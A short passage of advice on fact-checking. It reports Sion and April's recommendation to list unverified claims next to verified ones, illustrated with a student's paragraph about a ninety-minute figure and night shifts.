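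Sion and April also recommend listing the claims nobody has verified alongside those that have passed checks. For the student's paragraph, the list might show that the article exists and the ninety-minute figure matches it, but that nobody has checked whether night shifts caused the difference.
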